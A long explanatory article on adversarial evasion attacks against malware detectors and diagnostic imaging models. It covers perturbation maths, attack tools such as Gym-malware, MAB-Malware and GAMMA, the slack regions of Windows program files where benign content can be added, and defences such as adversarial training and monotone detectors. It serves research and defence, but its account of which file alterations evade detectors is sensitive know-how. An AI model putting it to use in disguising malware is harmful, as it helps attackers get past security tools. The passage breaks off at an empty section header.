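# Adversarial attacks on malware detectors and medical imaging models: how they work and how real the threat is

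## How small changes mislead malware detectors and diagnostic models

Antivirus products and hospital imaging software both use classifiers, programs that assign an input to one of a few categories. A malware detector labels a file as malicious or harmless. (Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing data or locking a computer until the owner pays.) A diagnostic imaging model uses an X-ray, a CT scan or a photograph of the retina to estimate whether the patient has a disease. Engineers build these systems with machine learning, which means they fit a statistical model to many examples with known labels and then apply it to unlabelled inputs, instead of writing most of the rules by hand.

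A model that is accurate on ordinary inputs can still be fooled by someone who chooses the input. According to a taxonomy of machine learning attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers showed this for spam filters in 2004, and two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks in 2013. In these attacks, called evasion, the attacker changes only the model's input. Evasion differs from poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from, and from prompt injection, where the attacker places text in data so that a language model reading it follows the text as an instruction.

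### From a file or a scan to a score

A classifier works on numbers, so software must first convert the input into them. A scan needs almost no conversion, because a digital image already consists of brightness values. For a program, engineers choose what to measure, such as the size of the file, the words in it, and the Windows functions it uses. Each measurement is called a feature. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the problem space, which contains the real files or images, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that a model computes from them. An attacker can do calculations in feature space but has to deliver a real file or image.

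The model computes a score for each possible label from the features and picks the label with the highest score. With only two labels, one score s is enough. Many models turn it into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which gives 50% at a score of 0 and approaches 100% as the score rises and 0% as it falls. The operator then sets a threshold, and an attack succeeds when it pushes the score across it. A hospital screening for a dangerous disease may flag everything above 20% and accept the false alarms. An antivirus company has reason to set a much higher threshold, since each false alarm blocks legitimate software.

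### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model misclassifies it, while what it really is stays the same. The malware is still malware; the patient still has the tumour. The change itself is the perturbation, usually written δ. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term and posed the search as an optimisation problem. In general form, for a model f and an input x:

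find the smallest δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), while the true label of x + δ is the same as that of x.

Szegedy and colleagues sought a particular wrong label, measured the size of δ as a Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) and kept every pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The smallest δ is then the distance from the input to the decision boundary, the surface where the model's label changes. A real attacker can use any change that works, but the smallest change measures how fragile the model is at that input. For malware detectors, researchers more often report an evasion rate, the share of altered malicious files that a detector labels harmless.

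No formula can check the condition on the true label. For images, researchers usually replace it with a limit on the size of δ, reasoning that a change too small to see cannot have altered what the picture shows, but this replacement does not work for programs.

### A worked example

The simplest classifier, a linear one, multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose such a model examines a scan of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, and its weights have an average absolute value of 0.01. Some weights are positive, so brightening those pixels raises the disease score, and others are negative, so brightening those pixels lowers it. For one patient the score is 1, which the sigmoid function converts to a 73% probability of disease.

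An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. (Pixels already at full black or white complicate this slightly.) On a screen with 256 grey levels, 0.02 is about five levels. Each pixel lowers the score by 0.02 times the size of its weight, on average 0.0002, which is nothing much. But all 10,000 push the same way:

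0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2.

The score falls from 1 to −1 and the probability from 73% to 27%. With a threshold of 50%, half the change would have been enough to reach it. A hospital with a threshold of 20% would still flag the patient at 27%, so the attacker would need to change each pixel by about 0.024.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue that small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's score. If each pixel can change by at most ε, a linear model's score can move by ε times the average size of the weights times the number of pixels. More pixels therefore increase the effect on the score without making the change more visible. When they attacked a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The change was large, a quarter of the range from black to white,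 partly because the images have only 784 pixels.

Modern diagnostic models are deep neural networks, which have many layers and no single list of weights. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks still behave almost linearly over short distances, because designers favour components that are easy to train. The attacker therefore uses the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient is a list of how quickly the model's error rises as each pixel brightens, and one calculation produces the whole list. Moving every pixel of a photograph by ε in the direction that increased the error changed the label it received from GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network. That ε was no larger than the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image.

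### Why random noise does far less

If the same 10,000 pixels each move by 0.02, up or down with equal probability, most of the contributions cancel. If all the weights have the same size, the expected shift is zero and the typical shift (one standard deviation) is 0.02 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth of the worst-case shift. Weights of unequal size raise the figure a little, but it remains far below the worst case.

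| Change to each pixel | Score | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 73% |
| 0.02, random direction | typically 0.98 to 1.02 | 72.7% to 73.5% |
| 0.01, worst direction | 0 | 50% |
| 0.02, worst direction | −1 | 27% |

Noise would need an amplitude of about 1 per pixel, the full range from black to white, before a typical shift was large enough to reach the 50% threshold. Szegedy and colleagues found a similar result in experiments. When they added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

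The factor of 100 in the example is the square root of the number of pixels, which reflects a general result. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves that linear classifiers tolerate more random noise than worst-case change by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary does not curve too sharply, and finds that deep networks fit it closely. It also shows that the factor drops to √(d/m) for an attacker who can search only within m randomly chosen directions. With 100 directions out of 10,000, the attacker needs ten times the minimum change, which may still be too little to notice. So a model can pass every test with noisy scans, including noise from a poor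 scanner, and still be vulnerable to an attacker who chooses the noise.

A toy example in the 2015 paper shows how a classifier can be accurate without being robust. The task is to separate images of a vertical line from images of a horizontal one, and the vertical images are very slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier that only adds up brightness makes no errors, but a barely perceptible change in brightness reverses its answer. A more flexible classifier that captures the direction of the line can be fooled only by changing the line itself. Researchers still disagree about how far this explains the vulnerability of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues blame linearity, Fawzi and colleagues blame classifiers that are too inflexible for their task, and NIST mentions a further possibility, that models rely on features that predict well but do not match human perception.

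### What the attacker knows

The worked example was a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's parameters, such as its weights. Attackers can get these because some companies publish their models, and anyone willing to take apart a product that runs on customers' own computers may be able to extract its model. According to NIST, white-box attacks are also worth studying because a defender who wants to know the worst case should assume a fully informed attacker.

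In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the model's parameters and can at most send inputs and see outputs. If the system returns a probability, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and seeing how the probability changes. If it returns only a label, the attacker can trace the decision boundary by trial and error. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That many are easy to run against a program on the attacker's own machine but hard to send unnoticed through a hospital's imaging system.

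Attackers who can rarely or never query the target can use a transfer attack. They train or obtain a substitute model, compute the perturbation on it with white-box methods, and use the perturbed input against the target. This works because models with the same task tend to learn similar decision boundaries, but its success varies widely. When Szegedy and colleagues altered digits to defeat one linear classifier, the altered digits caused an error rate of 87.1% in a nearly identical classifier and 9.8% in a network of a different design.

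An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Many published defences looked strong until they faced such an attack. NIST cites work by Tramèr and colleagues, who got past 13 of these defences by tailoring an attack to each.

### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training is the defence with the longest record. The developer generates adversarial examples against the model during training and adds them, correctly labelled, to the training data. In the first practical version, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a digit classifier's error rate on attacked inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the hardened model was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%, so confidence gave little warning of an error. Training on random noise instead helped little, for the same reason that random noise rarely fools a model, and the two control models trained this way still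 had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% on attacked inputs.

Training a model on attacked examples takes computing time and usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs, which is a serious drawback in diagnosis. The protection also depends on which attack the developer trained against. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, tested this defence on three families of Windows malware, using an attack program that learns which alterations succeed. Ordinary detectors, and detectors retrained once on attacked files, often stayed vulnerable, with evasion rates as high as 90%. When attacks and retraining alternated repeatedly, with each new detector facing fresh attacks and learning from all the earlier ones, evasion fell to between 0 and 1.89%. The result is encouraging, but the same attack program was used for both training and testing, so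 the study doesn't show how well the detector would handle alterations that program doesn't make.

Nobody has a general defense against these attacks. NIST calls designing models that resist evasion while keeping their accuracy "an open problem", and *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes even resistance to small, strictly bounded perturbations as largely unsolved.

### Programs have to run

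Most Windows programs come in the Portable Executable (PE) format. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) divides such a file into headers, which tell Windows how to load the program; sections, which contain the code, its data and resources such as icons; and leftover data at the end, which Windows never loads into memory. Some of the file's contents therefore affect a detector's measurements but have little or no effect on what the program does.

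The oldest detectors compare a file with a database of signatures from known malware, so they miss anything new. Static detection classifies a program using only its file, including the bytes, readable text and header statistics. Dynamic detection runs the program in an isolated environment and records which files and settings it changes and what it contacts over the network. Static detection is quick enough to use on every file. Dynamic detection takes longer, but to mislead it, an attacker has to disguise the program's behaviour, and rearranging the file is not enough.

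The mathematics of the worked example does not carry over directly to programs. An attacker can compute new pixel values and write them straight into an image. For a program, the attacker can compute a list of features that the model would score as harmless, but there may be no working program with those features, and no formula converts the list back into a file. Attackers instead change the file itself and check how the score changes. Jurečková and colleagues therefore also require, in their definition of an adversarial file, that the perturbation come from a set of permitted alterations and that the altered program do what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues settle for running both through a set of tests.

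How much a malware file changes hardly matters. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) point out that limiting the size of a change makes sense for images because people decide what an image shows and often look at the same image as the machine. But with malware, "Humans are not the judge of whether or not a file is malicious." A file that still does its damage after 1,000 bytes are altered is still malware, and 100 changed bytes are no more conspicuous than ten. Nasr and colleagues still count changed bytes to measure how hard an attack is. Pierazzi and colleagues, however, require an altered program to look plausible to an analyst who inspects it by hand. Both positions seem right for different files, since hardly anyone inspects an ordinary attachment, but security staff do open suspicious ones.

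### Scans usually have to look right

Unlike malware, a scan has no function to preserve, so an attacker can set its pixels to any value in their range. But a clinician who sees speckle or a strange texture may look more closely or repeat the scan, so most attacks on diagnostic models keep each pixel close to its original value. This limit loosens if software acts on the image before anyone views it. Painting a convincing tumour into a scan is a different kind of attack, because it aims to mislead the radiologist as well as the model.

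According to *LatAtk*, a 2025 paper on attacks against medical images, Ma and colleagues found that medical images need smaller perturbations than everyday photographs to mislead a model, but that software can detect the attacked images more easily. *LatAtk* attributes the easier detection to changes that spread well outside the diseased area.

An attacker also has to get the altered image to the model. Scanners produce images in a standard format, DICOM, which combines the image with details of the patient and the examination. Hospitals store and distribute these files through a picture archiving and communication system, or PACS. *Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment* (2023) describes a router at the University of California, San Francisco, that sends each new scan both to the PACS and to a server that runs the models. Clinicians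 open the results from their PACS workstations. An attacker who altered only the copy sent to the model would leave the radiologist's copy unchanged. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (2024) describes a design in which the scan goes to the PACS first and from there to a model in the cloud. The model's markings return to the PACS, where a radiologist checks them, and its measurements go into the written report.

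### What decides whether an attack matters

A high success rate in a laboratory is weak evidence of danger on its own. The danger also depends on what access the attacker needed, whether to the model's parameters, its scores, only its labels, or the hospital network, and on how many queries and how much computing time and expertise the attack required. An attack that takes weeks of specialist work can still be worthwhile if the result can be reused on thousands of files.

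A malware author benefits directly when a file evades detection. It is harder to say who would benefit from an altered scan, and the attacker may have simpler ways to achieve the same end, such as falsifying the report. The failure of one component also need not mean the failure of the system. A signature database or a dynamic detector may still catch a file that passes a static model, and a radiologist may still catch a diagnostic model's wrong reading.

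Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries have very rarely used gradient-based attacks to do specific harm to a working system. They write that the usual explanation is that such attacks are rarely the easiest way for adversaries to get what they want.

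## Evading research malware detectors for Windows programs

Many published attacks on Windows malware detection target the same two static detectors, MalConv (a neural network) and EMBER (a decision-tree model). Anyone can download these two, retrain them and query them without limit, whereas antivirus companies keep their own models secret.

### MalConv and EMBER

Raff and colleagues introduced MalConv in 2017. It takes up to about two million raw bytes of a file, and no expert chooses which parts to measure. According to *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), the network converts each byte into eight numbers, slides a set of filters along the file and keeps only each filter's strongest response. A final stage combines those responses into a score. The location of a filter's strongest response doesn't matter, so bytes that Windows never loads can affect the score as much as the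 program's code does.

EMBER, which Anderson and Roth published in 2018, consists of a set of file measurements, a dataset of those measurements for 1.1 million files, and a classifier. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) lists the measurements as file size, header fields, the name and size of each section, imported Windows functions, statistics about readable text, and how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. The classifier uses gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree applies a short series of yes-or-no tests to the measurements and then raises or lowers the file's score a little, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Anderson and Roth reported that the original model caught more than 98.2% of malware while flagging fewer than 1% of harmless files, and more than 92.99% while flagging fewer than 0.1%.

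A decision tree's score jumps when the answer to one of its tests changes and is otherwise constant, so it has no useful gradient. The white-box method from the previous section therefore works on MalConv but not directly on EMBER. Attackers of EMBER usually modify the file and check how the score changes.

Ponte, Gibert and colleagues trained 30 detectors on the same files and attacked them with 5,000 malicious programs, allowing up to 500 queries per program. On ordinary test files, MalConv and the EMBER trees both had an F1 score of 0.99, a measure that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Under attack, the EMBER trees scored 0.80 for robustness and MalConv scored 0.18. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of attacked files still detected, averaged over attacks of increasing size. The trees also did better on newer programs from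 2019 to 2022, with an average F1 score of 0.78 against MalConv's 0.52. BBDNN, another network that reads raw bytes, scored 0.79 for robustness, so reading raw bytes does not by itself make a detector fragile.

### Why a program file has room for harmless changes

Windows ignores any part of a program file that the headers do not point to. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) describe where this unused space is. Every file begins with a small program for DOS, the predecessor of Windows, which the format keeps for compatibility. Sections have to start at multiples of a fixed number of bytes, which leaves gaps between them. A file can also contain sections that the program never uses, and any amount of data after the last section. An attacker can fill this space without affecting what the program does, but this changes the bytes that MalConv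 reads and many of the quantities that EMBER measures.

Most attacks add content to a program because removing it is harder. A program that loses an imported function will probably crash when it tries to call that function. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) note in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that removing such an import requires the source code, which criminals who rent their malware may not have.

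This is also why a change in feature space may not match any real program. Suppose an attacker calculates that a 1 MB file would pass as harmless if zeros made up 5% of its bytes instead of 10%. Deleting half the zeros would probably break the program. Adding 1 MB of nonzero bytes would bring the share down to 5%, but it would also double the file's size, which EMBER measures too, and shift the shares of the other 255 byte values. The attacker would then have changed hundreds of features instead of one, and the new combination may look more suspicious than the old one.

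Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints that an attack has to meet before it counts as an attack on real programs:

- Available transformations: the attacker uses only changes that they can actually make to a file, and make automatically.
- Preserved semantics: the altered program passes tests that it still does what the original did.
- Plausibility: the altered program looks genuine to an analyst.
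- Robustness to preprocessing: the change survives any clean-up that the defender applies before the classifier runs. If the defender strips out unused data, for example, an attack hidden there disappears.

Attacks that work on actual files automatically meet the first constraint. There is much less evidence that they meet the other three, and for the second, the evidence is often just an argument that the changes should be harmless.

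### The attacks of 2018 to 2021

The early attacks on MalConv used the network's own gradient. In 2018 Kolosnjaji and colleagues used it to choose bytes to append to malicious files, which left the program's code unchanged. According to Jurečková and colleagues, Suciu and colleagues found in 2019 that MalConv is especially vulnerable to appended bytes because it does not record where in a file a pattern occurs. Suciu and colleagues also found that attacks work less well on models trained with large datasets, so results from small laboratory models may exaggerate the danger.

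In 2018, Anderson and colleagues published Gym-malware, which introduced reinforcement learning to these attacks. The program alters a file, receives a reward if the file evades the detector, and comes to favour the alterations that earned rewards. Košťál and Jureček report that it evaded its target with 10% to 24% of 200 test files, only about two percentage points better than random alterations. Anderson's team also uploaded files to VirusTotal, a website that scans each file with dozens of commercial antivirus engines. For one collection, the trained program reduced the median number of engines raising an alarm from 54 of 65 to 26, but random alterations reduced it to 16.

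The most effective single alteration was packing, which compresses a program and attaches code that unpacks it in memory. A static detector then measures mostly the compressed data and the unpacking code. Packing is a common disguise that needs no machine learning, so part of the attacks' success in these experiments may have little to do with weaknesses specific to machine learning.

Two later attacks searched more efficiently. MAB-Malware tries different kinds of alterations and gradually favors those that most often help files evade detection. Once a file evades detection, it removes the unnecessary alterations, which also lowers the risk of breaking the file. GAMMA inserts content from harmless programs into malware, keeps the variants that the detector rates least malicious, and recombines them. The attacker can set a penalty for making the file larger.

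The table gives the results that Košťál and Jureček collected for these attacks and two successors from 2024.

| Attack | Result against research detectors | Result against commercial engines |
|---|---|---|
| Gym-malware (2018) | 10–24% evasion | median alarms down from 54 to 26 of 65, one collection |
| MAB-Malware (2020) | 74–97% evasion | 32–48% evasion |
| GAMMA (2021) | 74% evasion of EMBER, in a later test | average alarms down from 46.6 to 34.5 |
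| AMG (2024) | 54% evasion of EMBER, 11% of MalConv | 2.3% evasion on average |
| MalwareTotal (2024) | 98.7% evasion of EMBER | 93% and 99% evasion of two products |

The rows come from different files, thresholds and query limits, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. The difference between the columns matters more. AMG had learned which alterations fool EMBER, but it did worse against commercial engines than random alterations, which evaded 11.65% of them, about five times as many as AMG. MalwareTotal was the exception and succeeded against products, perhaps partly because its alterations included a commercial packer.

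### The 2026 dataset of altered malware

Košťál and Jureček ran five attack programs, one of them in two versions, on tens of thousands of real malware files. They kept at most one altered version of each file, preferring those that had low EMBER scores and had not grown much in size. The resulting public dataset has two collections, one grouped by family (programs with a common origin) and the other by type (such as spyware or viruses).

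| | Grouped by family | Grouped by type |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | 44,607 | 34,327 |
| Originals that EMBER detected | 18,750 (42.1%) | 25,204 (73.4%) |
| Detected originals that evaded EMBER once altered | 18,441 (98.35%) | 23,239 (92.20%) |
| Altered files in the dataset | 44,347 | 33,596 |

The evasion rates of 98.35% and 92.20% therefore cover only files that EMBER detected before they were altered. It missed more than half of the unaltered files in the family collection. The rates also apply to an attacker who can try six tools on each file and use EMBER's score to choose the best result. In the family collection, EMBER flagged 3,001 files only after they were altered, and one tool was responsible for nearly all of these.

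Košťál and Jureček did not check whether the altered files still work. They considered this out of scope and relied on the tools, which all aim to make only changes that don't affect how a program runs. They acknowledge that such tools sometimes produce broken programs. Their quality checks also found that one tool had returned the same output for many different inputs, or had returned the input unchanged, and they replaced those files. Another tool had produced files larger than a gigabyte. A broken program is no threat even if it passes a detector, so the two percentages are upper limits on the share of working malware that got through. It is unknown how far below them the true figures are.

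EMBER is also an old target. EMBER2024, a successor trained on files from 2023 and 2024, detected 97.6% of the original files in the family collection and was hard for all the attack programs to evade. The tools that Košťál and Jureček tried could not evade advanced classifiers within reasonable limits on time and file size.

The VirusTotal results support the same conclusion. The researchers selected ten engines from products with top ratings in an independent test, and most of these resisted the altered files well. Some of the other engines were highly vulnerable to files from most of the attack programs. Attacks that had targeted EMBER transferred poorly, especially to the leading products, while attacks aimed at other models generally did better. A near-perfect score against EMBER is therefore weak evidence that an attack would evade the antivirus on an ordinary computer. The VirusTotal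 figures are also an imperfect guide, because engines there may run without features that customers get, such as dynamic analysis in the cloud.

A smaller study found a bigger effect on commercial engines. In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose Windows functions that malware could import but not use, so that the malware would resemble a particular kind of harmless software, such as office tools. Their detector, which looked only at imports, caught 87.5% of malware before the attack, 30% after the model's choice of 20 functions was added, and 87% after 20 random functions were added instead. When they added 50 imports to each of ten real malware files, the average number of VirusTotal engines that flagged a file fell from about 49 to 22.

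Ten files is a small sample, and the VirusTotal test did not compare the chosen imports with random ones, so some of the drop in alarms may come from the rebuilt files no longer matching known signatures. Dautartas and colleagues argue that the alteration's design keeps the programs working, but they report no test of this. Twenty-two alarms are still enough to warn anyone who checks a file with many engines, though a typical computer runs only one.

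### Retraining on altered files

For adversarial training, Jurečková and colleagues give separate results for each of their three malware families. Their detectors used EMBER's measurements.

| Malware family | Evasion with no defence | After one retraining | After repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

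One round was nearly enough for Mokes but almost useless for DCRat, because the attack program found other alterations. The repeated process took three to five rounds. For Strab, the average number of queries per successful evasion rose from 31 to 3,118. Accuracy on unaltered files stayed at 100% for Mokes, and rose from 90% to 98% for Strab and from 98% to 100% for DCRat.

The experiments were small, with 250 malicious and 250 harmless files per family. The percentages fit test sets of about 50 malicious files, so 1.89% is probably one file out of 53. Zero successes in 50 attempts would be compatible with a true evasion rate of up to about 6%. The tests also had too few harmless files to show whether the detector meets the false-alarm rate of 0.1% or less that EMBER's designers considered. The attacker was adaptive in that it could query the final detector and search for new combinations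 of alterations, but it could use only alterations that had already appeared in training.

Research on Android suggests that this limit matters. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained an attack program that transplants pieces of harmless apps into malware. Detectors retrained against it held white-box attackers to a success rate below 17%, whether the attackers used the same program or an older method called APG. Retraining against APG instead left detectors more than five times as vulnerable to the new program. Protection also weakened when attackers could make alterations that the defender had not used in training. Companies have to update detectors with newly labelled apps to keep up with new malware. When the researchers did this with a hardened detector, it regained accuracy but lost robustness unless the updates also included apps altered by an attack.

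Retraining also depends on correct labels. Košťál and Jureček added their altered files to the training data of new detectors. Evasion became harder when the files were labelled correctly. But when the researchers labelled them as harmless and they made up 0.5% of the training data, evasion rose from 26.1% to 92.8% in the family collection. The F1 score on ordinary files stayed at about 0.996, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. A company that uses existing detectors to help label new files could mislabel altered files by accident, because those files may already have fooled the detectors.

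### Models in which additions cannot lower the score

Most attacks add harmless content until it outweighs the evidence of malice. Lowd and Meek used this idea on spam filters more than twenty years ago, before these detectors existed, and it also worked on the Cylance antivirus in 2019. A monotone model prevents such attacks because its suspicion score can never fall when a feature increases.

Gimenez and colleagues prove when this gives a guarantee. Let φ(P) be the features of a program P, f the model and τ the threshold for an alarm. Suppose that no alteration available to the attacker can reduce any feature. Then an altered program P′ has φ(P′) ≥ φ(P) in every feature. If f is monotone, it follows that

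f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P)) ≥ τ,

so malware that the detector caught before the change is still caught afterwards, however much content the attacker adds. Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse: any detector that is robust against a given set of alterations can be rewritten as a monotone model with suitably processed features.

The guarantee fails if the attacker can lower a feature, and many of EMBER's features can be lowered. For example, adding bytes of one value to a file lowers every other value's share of the byte histogram. When Gimenez and colleagues trained a monotone network on EMBER's features, it resisted fewer attacks than an ordinary network. They therefore selected 40 features that are hard to reduce without the source code, such as the number of sections and the number of imported functions.

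They also built ERDALT, a detector that learns which combinations of features are safe. For example, if an attacker replaces one Windows function with another that does the same job, the count of one falls and the count of the other rises, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT's first layer learns from examples of attacks to form such combinations and to discard features that it cannot make safe. A monotone network then computes the score. ERDALT's guarantee holds only if the training examples include every effect that an attacker's changes can have on the features. Gimenez and colleagues call the detector empirically robust and "*not* certifiably robust", although it has often been grouped with certified designs.

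They ran eight ready-made black-box attacks, with a limit of 60 seconds each, on 200 malicious files. The table gives the share of files that no attack could disguise. It reports accuracy as AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one; guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | Features | AUC | Files that resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
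| Neural network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | EMBER | 85.5% | 100% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | EMBER | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 40 selected | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotone gradient-boosted trees | 40 selected | 76.2% | 100% |

Most of the improvement for the trees came from the choice of features. Ordinary trees on the 40 features resisted 99% of the attacks. Making them monotone provided a guarantee, but it added only one percentage point and lowered the AUC by 16 points, which is a large loss. A simpler method did better than either. The researchers dropped every EMBER feature that the example attacks had been able to lower, and an ordinary random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, then resisted all the attacks with an AUC of 95.2%.

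None of these attacks was adaptive, so the results don't cover an attacker who knows which features a detector relies on and looks for a way to reduce one of them. The table also doesn't show how much malware each detector would catch at the very low false-alarm rates that antivirus products need, because AUC averages over all possible thresholds.

Monotone models lose accuracy because harmless features can no longer count in a program's favour. A monotone detector by Incer and colleagues (2018) caught about 13% less malware than an unrestricted one. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, reduced this loss for Android apps with a detector called MalSets. They start from the fact that an ordinary network adds up its evidence. If permission to send text messages contributes 3 to the suspicion score and each of ten harmless features contributes −0.5, the total is −2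 and the app passes.

MalSets instead gives each feature a value on many separate scales and keeps only the highest value on each scale. Adding a feature can raise a maximum but never lower it. MalSets then sums the maxima using weights that cannot be negative, so adding features cannot lower the final score. The step that assigns the values has no such restriction, so the model is less constrained in what it can learn than earlier monotone detectors were. MalSets also uses a general language encoder to convert each feature's text into numbers, so it can use names that did not exist when it was trained.

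Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets on apps from a 30-month period, with up to 100 transplanted pieces of harmless code per app. None of the five attacks ever evaded it, including a white-box attack adapted to its design. MalSets also had the highest F1 score under attack of all the detectors compared, and matched the best of them on unaltered apps. These results are stronger evidence than the ERDALT tests offer, because the attacker knew the defence. However, the guarantee covers only additions. Herzog and colleagues left out attacks that delete or disguise existing content, and they point out that the method does not directly apply to byte histograms and header values, which Windows detectors also use. Packing a Windows program, for instance, replaces much of what a static detector would measure.

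### Certificates from voting

Other certified detectors use randomised smoothing, a method from image recognition. They classify many damaged copies of a file and take a majority vote. If the vote is lopsided enough, a small change to the file cannot reverse it, and the defender can calculate from the margin how large a change the result can withstand.

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, applied it to EMBER's 2,381 features. Their detector makes 50 copies of a file's feature list, blanks out some groups of features in each and adds random noise to some of the rest. From the votes it computes p, a cautious lower estimate of the probability that a random copy gets the majority label, and then a safe radius

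R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In their example, 90 of 100 copies vote "malicious", p is about 0.78 and σ is 0.3, which gives a radius of about 0.23. No change to the features shorter than that should alter the verdict.

However, 0.23 is a distance in feature space, and attackers of malware detectors have no reason to keep their changes small by that measure. If the feature list includes the file's size as a plain count of bytes, adding a single byte moves the list by 1. The guarantee itself is also in some doubt, because its formula comes from a theorem about adding noise to every feature, whereas this detector blanks some features and adds noise to only a tenth of the rest.

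The defence did not reduce accuracy on clean files, which was 99.81%, against 99.75% for the ordinary detector. But the tests provide little evidence that it prevents evasion. Giri and colleagues altered malware with a tool that rewrites program code, and the undefended detector still caught 99.80% of it, which left few evasions for the defence to prevent. A gap between the detectors appeared only when they added random noise to the features, which is a much weaker test than changes chosen by an attacker, and they did not try an adaptive attack.

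Voting on raw bytes did poorly in the comparison by Ponte, Gibert and colleagues. With different versions of it added, MalConv's robustness fell from 0.18 to between 0.05 and 0.14, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to between 0.92 and 0.96. BBDNN also lost robustness, though two weaker networks gained some. The versions that vote on randomly damaged copies were also slow. One of them increased BBDNN's time per file on an ordinary processor from about 0.02 seconds to about 3 seconds. These versions were too slow to attack directly, so the researchers tested them only with files altered to fool other detectors, which probably did less damage than direct attacks would have.

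### Detectors built in stages

Commercial products rarely depend on one model. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues built an open system, OBELISK, based on what vendors disclose about their products. It first compares a file with 236 signatures of known malware and a list of known harmless programs. Files that match neither go to decision trees that use EMBER's features. The last stage runs the program in an emulator, which imitates Windows, and a neural network classifies the program's behaviour.

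The researchers altered 700 malicious files to simulate attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks on the most thorough version of OBELISK when the attacker did not know them, but only about 25% when the attacker did. One reason is that content copied from harmless programs sometimes matches a malware signature by chance, and an attacker who has the signatures can leave that content out. Vendors often store signatures on customers' computers, where a determined attacker can extract them, so it may be safer to plan with the lower figure.

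The more robust versions of this detector are slower. The most thorough one sends every file to the emulator unless an earlier stage identifies it as malicious or it is on the list of known harmless programs. Checking a file this way takes four seconds or more on average, about ten times as long as in the faster versions, where the decision trees settle the cases they are confident about and pass on only the doubtful files. The version that was quickest to train still caught about 96% of malware at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, but attackers could avoid the emulator by making a file look harmless enough to the trees. Its last stage was also trained on far fewer examples and stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. Even failed attacks slowed detection, because altered files were larger and more of them needed the slow final stage.

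Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues attacked OBELISK's early stages, or stand-ins for them, and then ran the resulting files through the complete system. They did not attack the whole system directly because trying hundreds of variants of each file would have meant waiting for the emulator every time. They also did not try to disguise what the malware does when it runs, because they lacked usable attack software. They therefore regard their robustness figures as upper limits, since an attacker willing to query the whole system would do at least as well.

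## The 2019 bypass of the Cylance antivirus

CylancePROTECT, an antivirus for company computers, relied more heavily on machine learning than competing products such as Symantec's. BlackBerry bought its maker, Cylance, for $1.4 billion in 2019. Cylance claimed that the product could detect malicious files two years before their authors created them. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), Cylance retrained its model only about every six months, whereas a conventional antivirus needs new signatures as new malware appears. In July 2019, two researchers got most of the malware they tried past the product by adding the same harmless text to every file.

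### How the researchers studied the product

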